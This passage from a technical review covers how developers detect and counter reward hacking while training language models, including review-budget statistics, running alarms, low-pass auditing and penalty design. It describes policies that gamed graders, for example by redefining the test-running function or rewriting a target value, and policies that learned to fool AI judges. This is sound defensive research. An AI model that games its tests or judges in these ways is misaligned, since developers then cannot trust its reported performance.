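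OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how long a visible pattern can go unexplained. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff measured the rise in November 2025, but it did not look especially alarming. They found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. It was a reward for a "nerdy" personality, which favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. A reviewer marking single answers right or wrong would have passed almost all the answers that mentioned goblins, because one mention does no harm and the problem was visible only in the number of mentions across answers.

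Automatic correction can speed up the response to exploits that a developer already knows how to recognize. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes training in which an automatic grader set the reward of every confirmed hack to zero before the update. The developers also regularly audited the models' work for new shortcuts. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training, although that figure leaves out any that the grader missed.

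### Forecasting the deadline

A developer could plan her reviews better if she knew in advance when hacking would take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict this from cheaper runs. They recorded 325 training runs of two small Qwen3 models on programming problems with known loopholes, and labeled each program with automatic tests instead of human reviewers. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks.

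Their simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy's answer to each prompt is correct, a hack, or something else, rather than training a language model. At each simulated step, it draws some answers from these probabilities. It then adjusts the probabilities for every prompt, using rules learned from real runs about how a reward on one prompt changes behaviour on the others. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of onset dates.

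Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others, the prediction was off by 23.5%. Onset evidently varies a great deal between runs with identical settings, so if one run goes wrong at step 200, the next may go wrong earlier.

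The 11.3% average slightly understates the error because one of the eight recipes has an error of exactly zero for both methods. This is probably because hacking never reached half of the outputs, and Deng and colleagues then count the last step as the onset. The average over the other seven recipes is 12.9%.

Some of the policies that hacked more often before training reached onset later. This seems to contradict the findings on exposure, but Lyu and colleagues ranked several tricks within one run, whereas Deng and colleagues compared policies and recipes that differed in many other ways. Generating more answers per prompt and starting with easy problems both made onset come earlier. Four prompt orders that Deng and colleagues chose using the simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders. For a developer with few reviewers, nearly doubling the time available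 may be easier than doubling the number of reviews.

These forecasts cover only loopholes that somebody has already found, because the simulator learns from labelled hacks. An onset at 50% is also a very late deadline for review, coming 34 steps after the exploit passes 5% in the doubling example. The developer should take an early date from the simulated range, subtract the turnaround, and aim to have her sightings well before the resulting date.

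### Alarms that a developer can check continually

Reviewers will find some accepted errors even in a healthy run, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when there are too many. She will also want to apply it after every review, because waiting for a scheduled check delays detection further. Ordinary significance tests fail when applied repeatedly like this, as do ordinary confidence intervals.

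Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms on streams of 1,200 items, where the alarm was supposed to go off if an AI judge started scoring differently from people. The usual method repeats a z-test on the most recent observations each time a new one arrives. It gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% in a second dataset. An alternative called an *e-process* gave false alarms on 3% of the streams in the first dataset, within Li's 10% limit.

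An e-process works like a running bet against the claim that the hacked share of outputs is within tolerance. Suppose the developer tolerates a share of 2% and wants to know if it has risen to about 10%. She starts with a score of 1 and reviews accepted outputs at random.

- For each accepted error, she multiplies the score by 10%/2%, or 5.
- For each correct output, she multiplies it by 90%/98%, or about 0.918.
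- If the score ever reaches 20, she raises the alarm.

If the true share is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1, so the expected score never rises above its starting value. Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the developer looks or when she stops. Two errors in the first two reviews would set off the alarm, and so would three in the first 24. If the share were 10% from the start, the alarm would take a little over 40 reviews on average, or about nine steps at 5 reviews per step.

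The guarantee suits training because the false-alarm limit holds even when the hacked share shifts as the policy changes, provided the share stays at or below 2%. Confidence sequences, by contrast, need a stable rate, even when they use reviews efficiently. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that sends people more of the items whose labels are hard to predict. On a dataset of chatbot comparisons, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative.

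The simple alarm's multipliers above are tuned to a share of 10%. If the true share were 5%, the score would show little upward trend and might not reach 20 for a very long time. The developer can fix this by keeping several scores, each tuned to a different share, and applying the same threshold to their average, which has the same guarantee.

A long healthy period delays the alarm more. If the share stays at 2% for 200 reviews, the score typically falls to around 1/30,000. When an exploit then raises the share to 10%, the score needs about 120 extra reviews to get back to 1. To avoid this, the developer can start a fresh score at regular intervals and divide the false-alarm allowance among the scores. With ten scores, each must reach 200 instead of 20, which takes about 70 reviews at a 10% share.

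This kind of alarm also responds only to the overall error rate. A reviewer who recognizes the same odd trick in two outputs has good reason to investigate even if the score is far below 20.

### Fixed test sets and fresh samples

New reviews are expensive, so a developer can instead label a few hundred outputs once and have the judge rescore them at intervals. Li did this with 200 chatbot answers that people had already rated. After every five items in the main stream, the current judge rescored one of the 200, and an e-process tracked the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings. The answers and ratings never change, so only a change in the judge can move the gap.

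Repeat scoring can reliably detect a change in the judge, and it takes no additional reviewer time. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient Gemini model, the alarm detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs on the main dataset, after a median of 498 items, or about 100 repeat scores. When the check was reduced to 50 answers and one repeat score every 20 items, the alarm detected the same switch in only 7% of runs. Developers need a check like this when they access the judge through another company's API, since the company may update the model without notice, and in self-play, where the judge can change along with the policy.

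A fixed set of old outputs cannot reveal that a policy has learned to exploit an unchanged judge, because the judge gives those outputs the same scores however badly it misjudges new ones. In Zhou's self-play experiment, a fixed set of early wrong answers would have shown a 65% acceptance rate at every check, while the same judge's acceptance rate on new wrong answers rose to 89%.

Reward models that learn from human labels have the same problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly and can only be the best fit to its training data, which come from the starting policy. As training moves the policy towards other kinds of output, the best fit to the old outputs is no longer the best fit to the new ones. Even an unlimited number of labels on the old outputs would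 not help.

To detect this kind of exploitation, people have to review fresh outputs from the current policy. Fresh samples can also show that a reward is not being exploited. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training runs that used an answer key as the trusted check to label all 25,600 of the policy's own answers. With a reward designed to reflect how sure the judge was, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below true accuracy for all 100 steps. A score on a fixed benchmark could not have shown this, because the policy's answers kept changing.

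The two checks are most informative together. If the error rate in fresh reviews rises while scores on the fixed set stay the same, the policy has probably moved into a blind spot of the judge, and the developer should look for an exploit. If both change, the judge has changed, and the developer should restore or recalibrate it before drawing conclusions about the policy.

This diagnosis fails if the fixed-set alarm is too slow. Li paired the fixed set with a second alarm for falling quality in new outputs, and simulated a judge that had become harsher while the product stayed the same. With 50 fixed answers and infrequent repeat scoring, the quality alarm usually went off long before the fixed-set alarm, and the system wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 fixed answers and more frequent scoring, it never made this error.

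Li's quality alarm used a strong AI judge to score the new outputs, with no human review. That is a reasonable way to save reviewers' time when monitoring a finished product, but during training a policy could learn to fool the judge. Its scores on new outputs would then stay high and its scores on the fixed set would not move, so neither alarm would go off.

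## Choosing reviews by their effect on the training update

Besides revealing an exploit, a review can help counter it if the label arrives before the policy's next update. The trainer can then correct the reward so that the update discourages the exploit. In this case, reviews are most useful for the outputs that training would otherwise reinforce most strongly, which the trainer can identify from the training log.

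### Why an exploit gains most when few others pass

If the judge accepts k of the 16 outputs in a group, each accepted output has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k). The last column of this table gives the sum of these advantages when every accepted output in the group is an exploit.

| Accepted outputs (k) | Advantage of each | Total push on exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 5.29 |
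| 4 | 1.73 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 6.93 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

An exploit that is the only accepted output in its group gets nearly seven times the push of an exploit that is one of twelve accepted outputs. A group's total push is largest when eight outputs pass, but checking that group takes eight reviews. If the developer used those reviews on eight groups with one accepted exploit each, she would cover a total push of 31 instead of 8.

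Groups with few accepted outputs also tend to come from hard prompts, where the policy has trouble earning the reward legitimately. But a lone accepted output may be the policy's first correct solution to a hard problem, in which case its large advantage is appropriate. The developer therefore needs someone to check these outputs instead of penalizing them all.

### Low-pass auditing, step by step

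Li and colleagues built a selection rule on this idea and tested it on LeetCode programming problems. At each training step, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 16 problems. An automatic checker took the place of a model judge. A program could exploit this checker by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests, which the checker would then run. Each problem's real tests served as the trusted check, in place of human reviewers.

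Their rule, low-pass auditing, works as follows at every step:

1. Count the accepted outputs in each group and set aside the groups that have none.
2. Sort the other groups from the fewest accepted outputs to the most, breaking ties at random.
3. Set the budget as a fraction of all the accepted outputs in the batch, such as a third.
4. Check every accepted output in the first group, then in the second, and so on until a group no longer fits into the remaining budget.
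5. Check that group with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of accepted outputs.
6. Give each exploit a penalty, recalculate the advantages and update the policy.

Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 accepted outputs. That is 24 in total, and the budget covers a third of them, or eight reviews. The developer uses six reviews on the first three groups. The fourth group would need six more, but only two are left, so she checks it with probability 2/6. On average she uses eight reviews. She never checks the group with twelve accepted outputs, so these reviews alone can't give her an unbiased estimate of the hacked share.

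Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves the smallest expected push toward exploits among rules that check whole groups, choose them only by their number of accepted outputs, and give every exploit the same penalty. The proof assumes that a review is worth no more in a group with many accepted outputs than in a group with few.

### What reward a caught exploit should get

Li and colleagues gave a caught exploit a lower reward than an ordinary failure. If the judge gives a reward of a for a pass and b for a failure, they replaced the exploit's reward with 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it. They found that replacing it with b was often too weak a correction. On LeetCode, a was 3.5 and b was 0.5, so a caught exploit got −2.5. For a judge that gives 1 or 0, it would get −1.

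Take a group with four exploits and twelve failures, in which reviewers check all four accepted outputs:

| Reward given to the exploits | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 (b) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (2b − a) | −1.73 | +0.58 |

Before the check, the group's mean reward is 1.25, so the exploits are 2.25 above it and the failures 0.75 below. If the exploits get b, all 16 rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training, so it no longer pushes the policy towards the exploits but doesn't push it away from them either. If they get −2.5, the mean falls to −0.25, which puts the exploits 2.25 below it and the failures 0.75 above, exactly reversing the update that the judge would have caused.

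A partial discount has no effect in this group. If the exploits got 2.0 instead of 3.5, they would still have the highest reward, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation would restore their advantage to +1.73. The same normalization means that any reward below b changes their advantage to −1.73. The size of the penalty does matter in groups that contain both exploits and correct outputs. If two of the four accepted outputs are correct, a reward of b gives each exploit an advantage of −0.38, while a reward of −2.5 gives each an advantage of −2.00.

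The choice made a large difference in training. Li and colleagues ran a version that checked the eight groups with the fewest accepted outputs at each step. When caught exploits got b, 46% of all outputs in the last ten of 40 steps were exploits, no better than the 42% from checking eight random groups. When caught exploits got 2b − a, 0.04% of outputs were exploits, and the run used about half as many checks.

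With the weaker correction, checking every accepted output did not always eliminate exploits. In three such runs, 1%, 8% and 21% of late outputs were still exploits, compared with none when Li and colleagues used 2b − a. One likely reason is that some programs solved the problem and also replaced the test function. The trusted check passed them as correct, so they kept their full reward, which continued to reinforce the trick. A human reviewer who marks only whether the final answer is right would also pass these programs.

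### How many checks turn the push around

Using 2b − a on a group of exploits changes its push from +x to −x, which lowers the total push by 2x. If every accepted output is an exploit, the developer has to check groups that carry more than half of the total push to make the total negative.

Suppose this is true of the five groups in the earlier example, whose total push is 30.1. Eight reviews in low-pass order cover 18.0 of that on average, which leaves a net push of 30.1 − 36.0, or −5.9, so training moves away from the exploit. Giving each group a one-in-three chance of being checked also takes eight reviews on average, but covers only 10.0. The net push is then +10.0, and the exploit keeps spreading even though the developer catches a third of the cases and penalizes every one it catches.

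The LeetCode runs followed this pattern, with a budget of a third of the accepted outputs. Each range covers three runs:

| Outputs checked | Exploits among all outputs, last 10 steps | Checks used |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% | 0 |
| Random single outputs | 46–56% | about 2,650 on average |
| Random groups | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest accepted outputs | at most 0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

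Low-pass auditing removed the exploit within about ten steps. It used fewer checks because the budget was a fraction of accepted outputs, and the judge accepted fewer outputs once the exploits were gone. In the first five steps, 55–63% of its checks caught an exploit, compared with 44–46% of checks in random groups. On problems outside the training set, policies trained with random-group checks produced exploits 49–62% of the time, while those trained with low-pass auditing did so at most 0.3% of the time. The share of correct programs was about the same under both rules, so removing the exploit mainly replaced false passes with ordinary failures.

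When Li and colleagues reduced the review budget to 10% of accepted outputs, low-pass auditing failed in both runs, with late exploit rates of 40% and 45%. At 20%, it worked in both runs, with rates below 0.3%, and needed about 60% as many checks as at 33%. The budget needed depends on how exploits are distributed among the groups, so another training loop could need more or less than 20%.

Below the threshold, a stronger correction can help if the developer applies it to the right quantity. With the 10% budget, Li and colleagues multiplied the change in each checked group's advantages by 3.1 to make up for exploits that nobody checked. This cut the late exploit rate to 0.04% with 456 checks. A much larger penalty of −11.5 only delayed the rise in exploits. The exploit rate was 2% around steps 16 to 20, rose to 10% by the end of the run, and reached 45% within ten steps when they continued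 the run. Both results come from single runs.

They also used the net push at the starting point to predict whether the exploit would die out or persist, with a negative push meaning that it should die out. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. A developer with human reviewers would struggle to use this test, because Li and colleagues calculated the push from about 1,000 prompts with trusted labels. One such set contained 5,250 accepted outputs, several times as many as low-pass auditing checked in a whole run.

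The size of the push was a poor guide to which rule worked better. Li and colleagues designed a rule that checked parts of groups and made the push more negative than low-pass auditing did. In a test with a 20% budget, however, its late exploit rate was 48%, compared with 31% for low-pass auditing. They didn't find the cause, though they showed that checking only some of several similar exploits adds a lot of noise to a single update.

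The 31% contrasts with an earlier result, in which the same rule with the same budget brought the exploit close to zero. Those runs started from step 80 of an unchecked training run, while this test started from step 120, when the policy had been learning the exploit for longer. One run isn't enough to establish why low-pass auditing failed in this test, but the result is a reason to start correcting rewards early.

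### Unbiased corrections can hurt training

A developer could also check accepted outputs at random and make the penalty larger to compensate for the exploits that escape. If each output has an inclusion probability p and a caught exploit should get a reward of c on average, the trainer gives it

a + (c − a)/p

Li and colleagues tested this *inverse-probability correction* on Countdown-Code, where a 3-billion-parameter model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The main exploit was to change the target in the solution file to the value of the model's own expression. A pass earned 1.2 and a well-formed failure 0.2, so 2b − a was −0.8. With p = 0.28, a caught exploit earned 1.2 − 2.0/0.28, or −5.94. The average reward for an exploit was therefore 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8, the same as if reviewers had checked everything.

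The correction is unbiased in the same sense as the estimate that combines judge scores with reviews, and it is also noisy, because most exploits keep their full reward while a few get a very large penalty. This noise widens the margin of error in an estimate, whereas in training it affects the step the policy takes on each batch.

The correction reduced the exploit to below 1% of late outputs in all three runs. But on new problems, its policies were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate than those trained with low-pass auditing, which used about the same number of checks. Low-pass auditing came within about two points of the accuracy achieved by checking every accepted output, using 28% of the labels.

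Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, makes the problem worse. Suppose a group of eight has four exploits and four failures, and reviewers catch one exploit. Its reward of −5.94 lowers the group's mean and raises its standard deviation. The caught exploit gets an advantage of −2.42, but the other three still get +0.59 each, and the failures only +0.17. A larger penalty would barely lower the caught exploit's advantage, because no output in a group of eight can have an advantage below −2.47. In a single run with this division, 19% of late outputs were exploits. The successful runs used GRPO without it.

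The developer can avoid this distortion by correcting advantages instead of rewards. Reviewers check whole groups at random. The trainer calculates how the labels change each advantage, divides that change by the group's inclusion probability, and adds the result to the original advantage. On average, this gives the same advantages as a full audit, even with the standard-deviation step. On LeetCode, the method did about as well as low-pass auditing, except that one of three runs ended with 3.4% exploits. On Countdown-Code, it also brought exploits down to about 2% or less, but accuracy on new problems was 8 to 11.5 points lower.

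The full audit had the same average update but did not lose this accuracy, so the loss must come from the noise or from how the method spread its checks over the groups. Li and colleagues recovered 6.8 points in one run by giving groups with few accepted outputs a higher inclusion probability. This is a practical compromise for a developer who wants every group to have some chance of review. However, Li and colleagues chose the probabilities using the 5,250 labels mentioned above, which they did not count in the budget.

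### Changing the gradient instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues leave the judge's reward unchanged and add a separate correction to the update. They reason that if the judge accepts every correct output, the fraction of outputs accepted is the fraction that are correct plus the fraction that are accepted errors. A correction that reduces accepted errors without changing the total accepted must therefore increase correct outputs by the same amount.

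Simply pushing against known errors does not guarantee this, because correct outputs and errors share the same model parameters. Imagine a model with two parameters and these effects:

| Small increase in | Correct outputs | Accepted errors | All accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Parameter 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The direction that reduces errors fastest lowers both parameters equally. Errors fall by 2, but correct outputs also fall by 1. *Projected audit correction* removes the part of this direction that would change total acceptance. Here it lowers only parameter 2, so errors fall by 1 and correct outputs rise by 1.

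With many parameters, the trainer needs two estimated gradients. One, g, is the direction that raises acceptance fastest, and it comes from the judge's verdicts. The other, h, is the direction that raises accepted errors fastest. It comes from the reviews, with each error that reviewers find divided by its inclusion probability. The trainer then subtracts a multiple of

h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g

from the ordinary update. Moya and colleagues prove that this reduces errors and increases correct outputs at that moment if the correction outweighs the pressure from the judge's reward. The proof assumes exact gradients and checks that cover all accepted errors. In practice, the trainer estimates both gradients from a small batch, and a low inclusion probability makes the estimate of h noisy.

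They tested the method on the digit-rewriting task, where the checker looked only at the last two digits. The policy was correct 30.5% of the time at the start. These are averages over five runs of 20 rounds each, with an automatic check against the right answer in place of reviews:

| Accepted outputs checked | Average number of checks | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.2% |
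| A quarter | 72 | 95.2% |
| All | 293 | 97.2% |

The random quarter was enough here, whereas a random third failed on LeetCode. Moya and colleagues made the correction at least as large as the ordinary update. They divided each error by its chance of review, so the correction did not shrink as they checked fewer outputs. The task was also simple, and its one dominant exploit was copying a wrong hint from the prompt.

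The projection mainly sped up learning. With all accepted outputs checked, accuracy after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it. The policies trained without it ended up just as accurate, at 96.1% with a quarter of accepted outputs checked and 98.4% with all of them checked.

The method then did badly on Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues report that the original version ruined the policy within one step when they trained all of the model's parameters. After they adapted it to their optimizer, exploits still rose to 65% of late outputs, compared with 15% without the projection. Their explanation is that the judge's reward reinforces exploits at every step, while the projected correction cannot oppose the reward's direction. On present evidence, a developer who can change the reward before the update has little reason to prefer projected audit correction.

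### Predicting where a label would change the advantages most

The number of accepted outputs is only a rough guide to the value of a review. A group with one correct output looks the same as a group with one exploit, but a review changes the update only in the second. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measure the value of a label directly. They calculate the advantages with the provisional rewards and again with the true ones, and take the distance between the two lists:

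gap = √(sum of squared differences in advantage)

In this setting, the policy answers each mathematics problem several times, and an answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. There is no separate judge. The trusted label is the problem's reference answer, which determines the reward for every answer. A human reviewer would have to solve the problem to provide this label, but could then mark all the answers quickly.

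Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and five of them agree. The gap depends on what the label reveals:

- If the common answer is right, the rewards don't change and the gap is 0.
- If none of the eight answers is right, all the true advantages are zero and the gap is 2.8.
- If the common answer is wrong but two of the other three are right, the gap is 5.3.

The label is worth most in the last case, because training would have reinforced five wrong answers and suppressed two correct ones.

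The developer can't calculate the gap without the label, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it. A small classifier estimates whether the most common answer is right, using the policy's internal activity and the distribution and lengths of the answers. CARE keeps the provisional rewards for the prompts that look most reliable, with less weight when the classifier is less sure. For the remaining prompts, a second classifier predicts how many of the less common answers are right, which determines the expected gap. CARE sends the prompts with the largest expected gaps for labeling and leaves the rest of this group out of training. Both classifiers learn from the labels as they come in.

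With labels for 20% of prompts, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the most varied answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing prompts with varied answers, a form of selection by uncertainty, did barely better than choosing at random. CARE closed most of the gap to full labelling for the smallest and largest models, and about half of it for the mid-sized one.

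Better selection explains only part of CARE's advantage. Wang and colleagues also chose the comparison method's 20% using the true gaps, which are unavailable in practice, and CARE still did better for all three models. The difference is that CARE leaves doubtful prompts out of training, whereas the comparison method used the common answer as the reward for every prompt without a label. Selection did contribute, since accuracy fell when they chose the labelled prompts at random from those the first classifier flagged as doubtful and kept the rest of CARE the same. A developer with few reviews can copy the easier part of this result by leaving doubtful groups out of the update when nobody has time to check them.

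Li and colleagues estimated how many checks a perfect predictor could save in a reward-hacking setting. On Countdown-Code, they gave the selection rule the trusted labels and had it choose the groups with the largest gaps. It matched low-pass auditing with 648 checks instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups whose accepted outputs were all correct. So even perfect knowledge would only have about halved the checks in that run, and simple counting already provided much of the benefit.

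### From automatic checks to people

None of these experiments used human reviewers during training. The labels were fast and almost always right, the policies had between half a billion and eight billion parameters, and the runs that tested low-pass auditing lasted only 40 steps. About a quarter of outputs were already exploits when those runs began. It is unknown whether low-pass auditing can stop a rare exploit from becoming common, or keep it suppressed over thousands of steps.

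Low-pass auditing also works only if exploits are common in groups with few accepted outputs. In the LeetCode runs where caught exploits received only b, the share of exploits found in groups with at least 12 accepted outputs rose from about half to over 80%. The groups with the fewest accepted outputs then contained no more exploits than random ones. A very lenient model judge could cause the same problem from the start. A judge that accepts 94% of outputs, as Zhou's did after self-play, accepts 15 of every 16 on average, so few groups would have a low number of accepted outputs.

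Speed is a more immediate obstacle. One low-pass LeetCode run used 1,385 checks in about two hours, or one every five seconds. If a person needed five minutes for each, the labels would take 115 hours of work. Ten reviewers could supply them if training paused at every step, but the run would then take more than half a day instead of two hours. If the labels arrived after the update, reviewers could still discover an exploit, but the update would already have reinforced it.

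The number of reviews needed also grows with the training run, unlike the number needed to estimate a hacked share. Low-pass auditing requires people to review a fraction of all accepted outputs, so a batch ten times as large needs about ten times as many reviews. In most large runs, people could correct rewards directly only in a small, high-risk part of training. Elsewhere, they would do better to identify exploits that an automatic check can then penalize at full speed.

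Reviewers' mistakes also do more harm here than in an estimate. Suppose the only accepted output in a group of 16 is a correct solution to a hard problem, and a reviewer wrongly calls it an exploit. With a reward of 2b − a, its advantage goes from +3.87 to −3.87, and training suppresses the kind of answer the policy most needs to learn. Low-pass auditing sends reviewers many lone accepted outputs on hard problems, where reviewers are most likely to be wrong. The developer could ask for a second opinion before applying the full penalty to a lone accepted output.

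The pattern of mistakes may matter more than their number. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that simulated monitors with random errors suppressed reward hacking at least as well as real automatic monitors of similar accuracy. A policy can learn to use a trick that every reviewer misses because the review instructions don't mention it, but not to exploit an occasional lapse of attention.

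## Dividing the budget among training loops and selection rules

A developer may train one policy on many kinds of task, or several policies at once, with a single team of reviewers for all of them. Each kind of task that has its own prompts and judge counts here as a separate loop. The developer has to decide how many reviews each loop gets, and then how to choose which of its outputs to review.

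### Sharing reviews to estimate the overall error rate

Suppose a team can do 1,000 reviews a week across three loops. The chat loop produces 50% of all accepted outputs, the coding loop 30% and the research loop 20%. From earlier reviews, the team estimates that about 1% of the chat loop's accepted outputs are hacked, 10% of the coding loop's and 30% of the research loop's, or about 9.5% of all accepted outputs.

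If each loop gets n random reviews, the variance of the overall estimate is the sum over loops of

w² × s² / n

where w is the loop's weight (its share of accepted outputs) and s is the standard deviation of a review result, √(q(1 − q)) for a hacked share of q. One more review in a loop lowers the variance by about w²s²/n². If a review there costs c, the reduction per unit of cost is w²s²/(c × n²). When this is higher in one loop than in another, the developer can gain by moving reviews to it. At the best division it is equal everywhere, so

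n is proportional to w × s / √c

Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. At equal cost, it divides the 1,000 reviews as follows:

| Loop | Weight (w) | Hacked share | s | w × s | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.5 | 1% | 0.099 | 0.050 | 215 |
| Coding | 0.3 | 10% | 0.300 | 0.090 | 389 |
| Research | 0.2 | 30% | 0.458 | 0.092 | 396 |

The overall estimate then has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Dividing the reviews in proportion to output (500, 300 and 200) gives 1.7 points, and reducing that to 1.4 would take about 1,380 reviews. But an equal three-way split gives 1.5 points, so the exact allocation matters little here.

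Differences in review time can change the division a lot. If a research output takes four times as long to review as the others, the same total time allows 154 chat reviews, 279 coding reviews and 142 research reviews. The research loop gets the fewest reviews but takes 57% of the team's hours.

The formula depends on hacked shares that the developer can only estimate. If 50 early reviews of the chat loop find no errors, s is zero and the loop gets no further reviews, even though 50 clean reviews are compatible with a hacked share of up to 5.8%. Using 5.8% instead of zero would give the chat loop 392 reviews, more than either of the other loops.

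The judge's own scores can't replace these estimates. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how to pick the best of several systems, such as chatbots, using a cheap model judge and occasional human audits. They prove that if the judge's bias differs between systems, no number of judge scores alone can guarantee the right choice. Their method concentrates audits where the judge is least reliable and the best system is still uncertain. In synthetic tests, it cost about half as much as auditing uniformly. Part of that saving isn't available in training, because a developer has to keep checking every loop that is still running, while someone choosing a chatbot can stop auditing the clearly worse ones.

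### A minimum for every loop

Neyman allocation can leave a small loop almost unreviewed. Suppose the developer adds a fourth loop that produces 2% of accepted outputs, reducing the chat loop's share by the same amount, and 1% of the new loop's accepted outputs are hacked. Neyman allocation gives the new loop nine reviews a week. If an exploit then grows to 5% of that loop's accepted outputs, nine reviews have only a 37% chance of including an example.

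Sixty reviews would raise that chance to 95%. The other loops would lose 51 reviews in total, which widens the overall margin of error by less than 3%, so the minimum is worth setting.

The minimum should be a number of reviews, not a percentage, because a loop's size hardly affects how many it needs. Small loops therefore need many reviews for their size. With twenty loops, a minimum of 60 reviews each takes 1,200 reviews a week, more than the team can do. The developer could spread the reviews over a longer period, merge similar loops, or settle for 50 each and miss more of the exploits that occur less than about 6% of the time.

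She also has to analyse the loops separately, which requires no extra reviews. Suppose there are twenty equal loops with 50 reviews each, the normal hacked share is 2%, and an exploit raises it to 22% in one loop. Across all 1,000 reviews, the expected number of hacked outputs rises from 20 to 30, a little over two standard deviations. In the affected loop, it rises from 1 to 11, which would almost never happen by chance.

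Li measured how much this matters on a stream of 1,200 chatbot answers covering six topics. A cheap model scored every answer on five criteria, and a stronger model, instead of human reviewers, rescored a random sample as the trusted check. After the first 300 answers, Li made the creative-writing answers less helpful, choosing bad ones that the cheap model still rated highly. One monitor pooled the topics, and the other tracked each separately, with a stricter alarm threshold because it ran more tests.

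| Drop in quality | Answers rescored | Runs missed by the pooled monitor | Runs missed by the separate monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 100% | 27% |
| Severe | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Severe | 30% | 58% | 5% |

Separate monitoring did not make up for too few checks. With 10% of answers rescored, it missed the mild drop in 98% of runs. When Li repeated the test on 28 combinations of topic and criterion with 30% of answers rescored, the detection rate ranged from zero to 100%. It was zero for every criterion on mathematics answers.

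Li tried three ways of spreading a fixed number of checks over the topics: uniformly, by topic, and with an algorithm that adjusted the division as it went. All three performed almost identically. In this experiment, looking at each topic separately mattered far more than adjusting how many checks each one got.

Monitoring more loops raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With twenty loops, the threshold for the running-score alarm described earlier would have to rise from 20 to 400 to keep the overall risk the same. If the hacked share in a loop then rose from 2% to 10%, the alarm would take about 80 reviews to detect it instead of about 40.

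Loops that use the same judge can still share the fixed set of labelled outputs used to check whether the judge has changed. Li pooled this set across topics because a new version of a judge probably scores everything differently, and splitting the 200 answers among six topics would weaken every test. A change that affected only the judge's scoring of code would be harder to detect with a pooled set.

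### Ranking loops before training starts

A developer can also give more reviews to the loops that look most vulnerable. Zhou proposes a score for this that she can calculate before any training:

risk score = false-positive rate × (1 − accuracy)

The score is the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that are errors the judge accepts. The developer can estimate it from the pass rate and a random sample of accepted outputs. It was about 0.51 in Zhou's main self-play setting and about 0.31 for a small model writing programs. For the strict Llama judge, it was at most 0.13, and the later inflation was weaker.

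The score correctly ranked Zhou's settings by severity of hacking, but it gives only an order, so a loop that scores 0.5 isn't necessarily twice as exposed as one that scores 0.25. Chance also matters, since Zhou's Gemma runs had the same starting score but not all of them started hacking.

The score also doesn't show how fast the judge's errors will grow. Zhou ran the frozen-judge test on models of three sizes. The 8-billion-parameter judge started with the lowest false-positive rate, 0.44, compared with 0.65 for the 4-billion one and 0.60 for the 14-billion one. It ended with the highest, 0.93, while the other two reached 0.89. A rare trick can be missing from the starting sample and still spread quickly.

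Changing the judge's instructions can make an old score useless. Zhou found that Llama and Mistral judges, given the same solutions to programming problems, rejected too many under a strict prompt and accepted far too many under a lenient one. The developer should measure the score again whenever she rewrites the prompt.

The score also treats all accepted errors as equally bad. A wrong answer to a school sum counts as much as a program that deletes a user's files, and a loop for a small experiment counts as much as one for a model that millions of people will use. Changing the weights in the allocation formula is one way to account for severity and use. If an accepted error in the research loop does three times as much damage as one elsewhere, tripling that loop's weight changes the division from 215, 389 and 396 reviews to 120, 217 and 663. The reviews then estimate damage instead of the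 number of errors. Somebody has to choose the factor of three and record it, because it can't be estimated from the reviews.

### Combining random and targeted reviews

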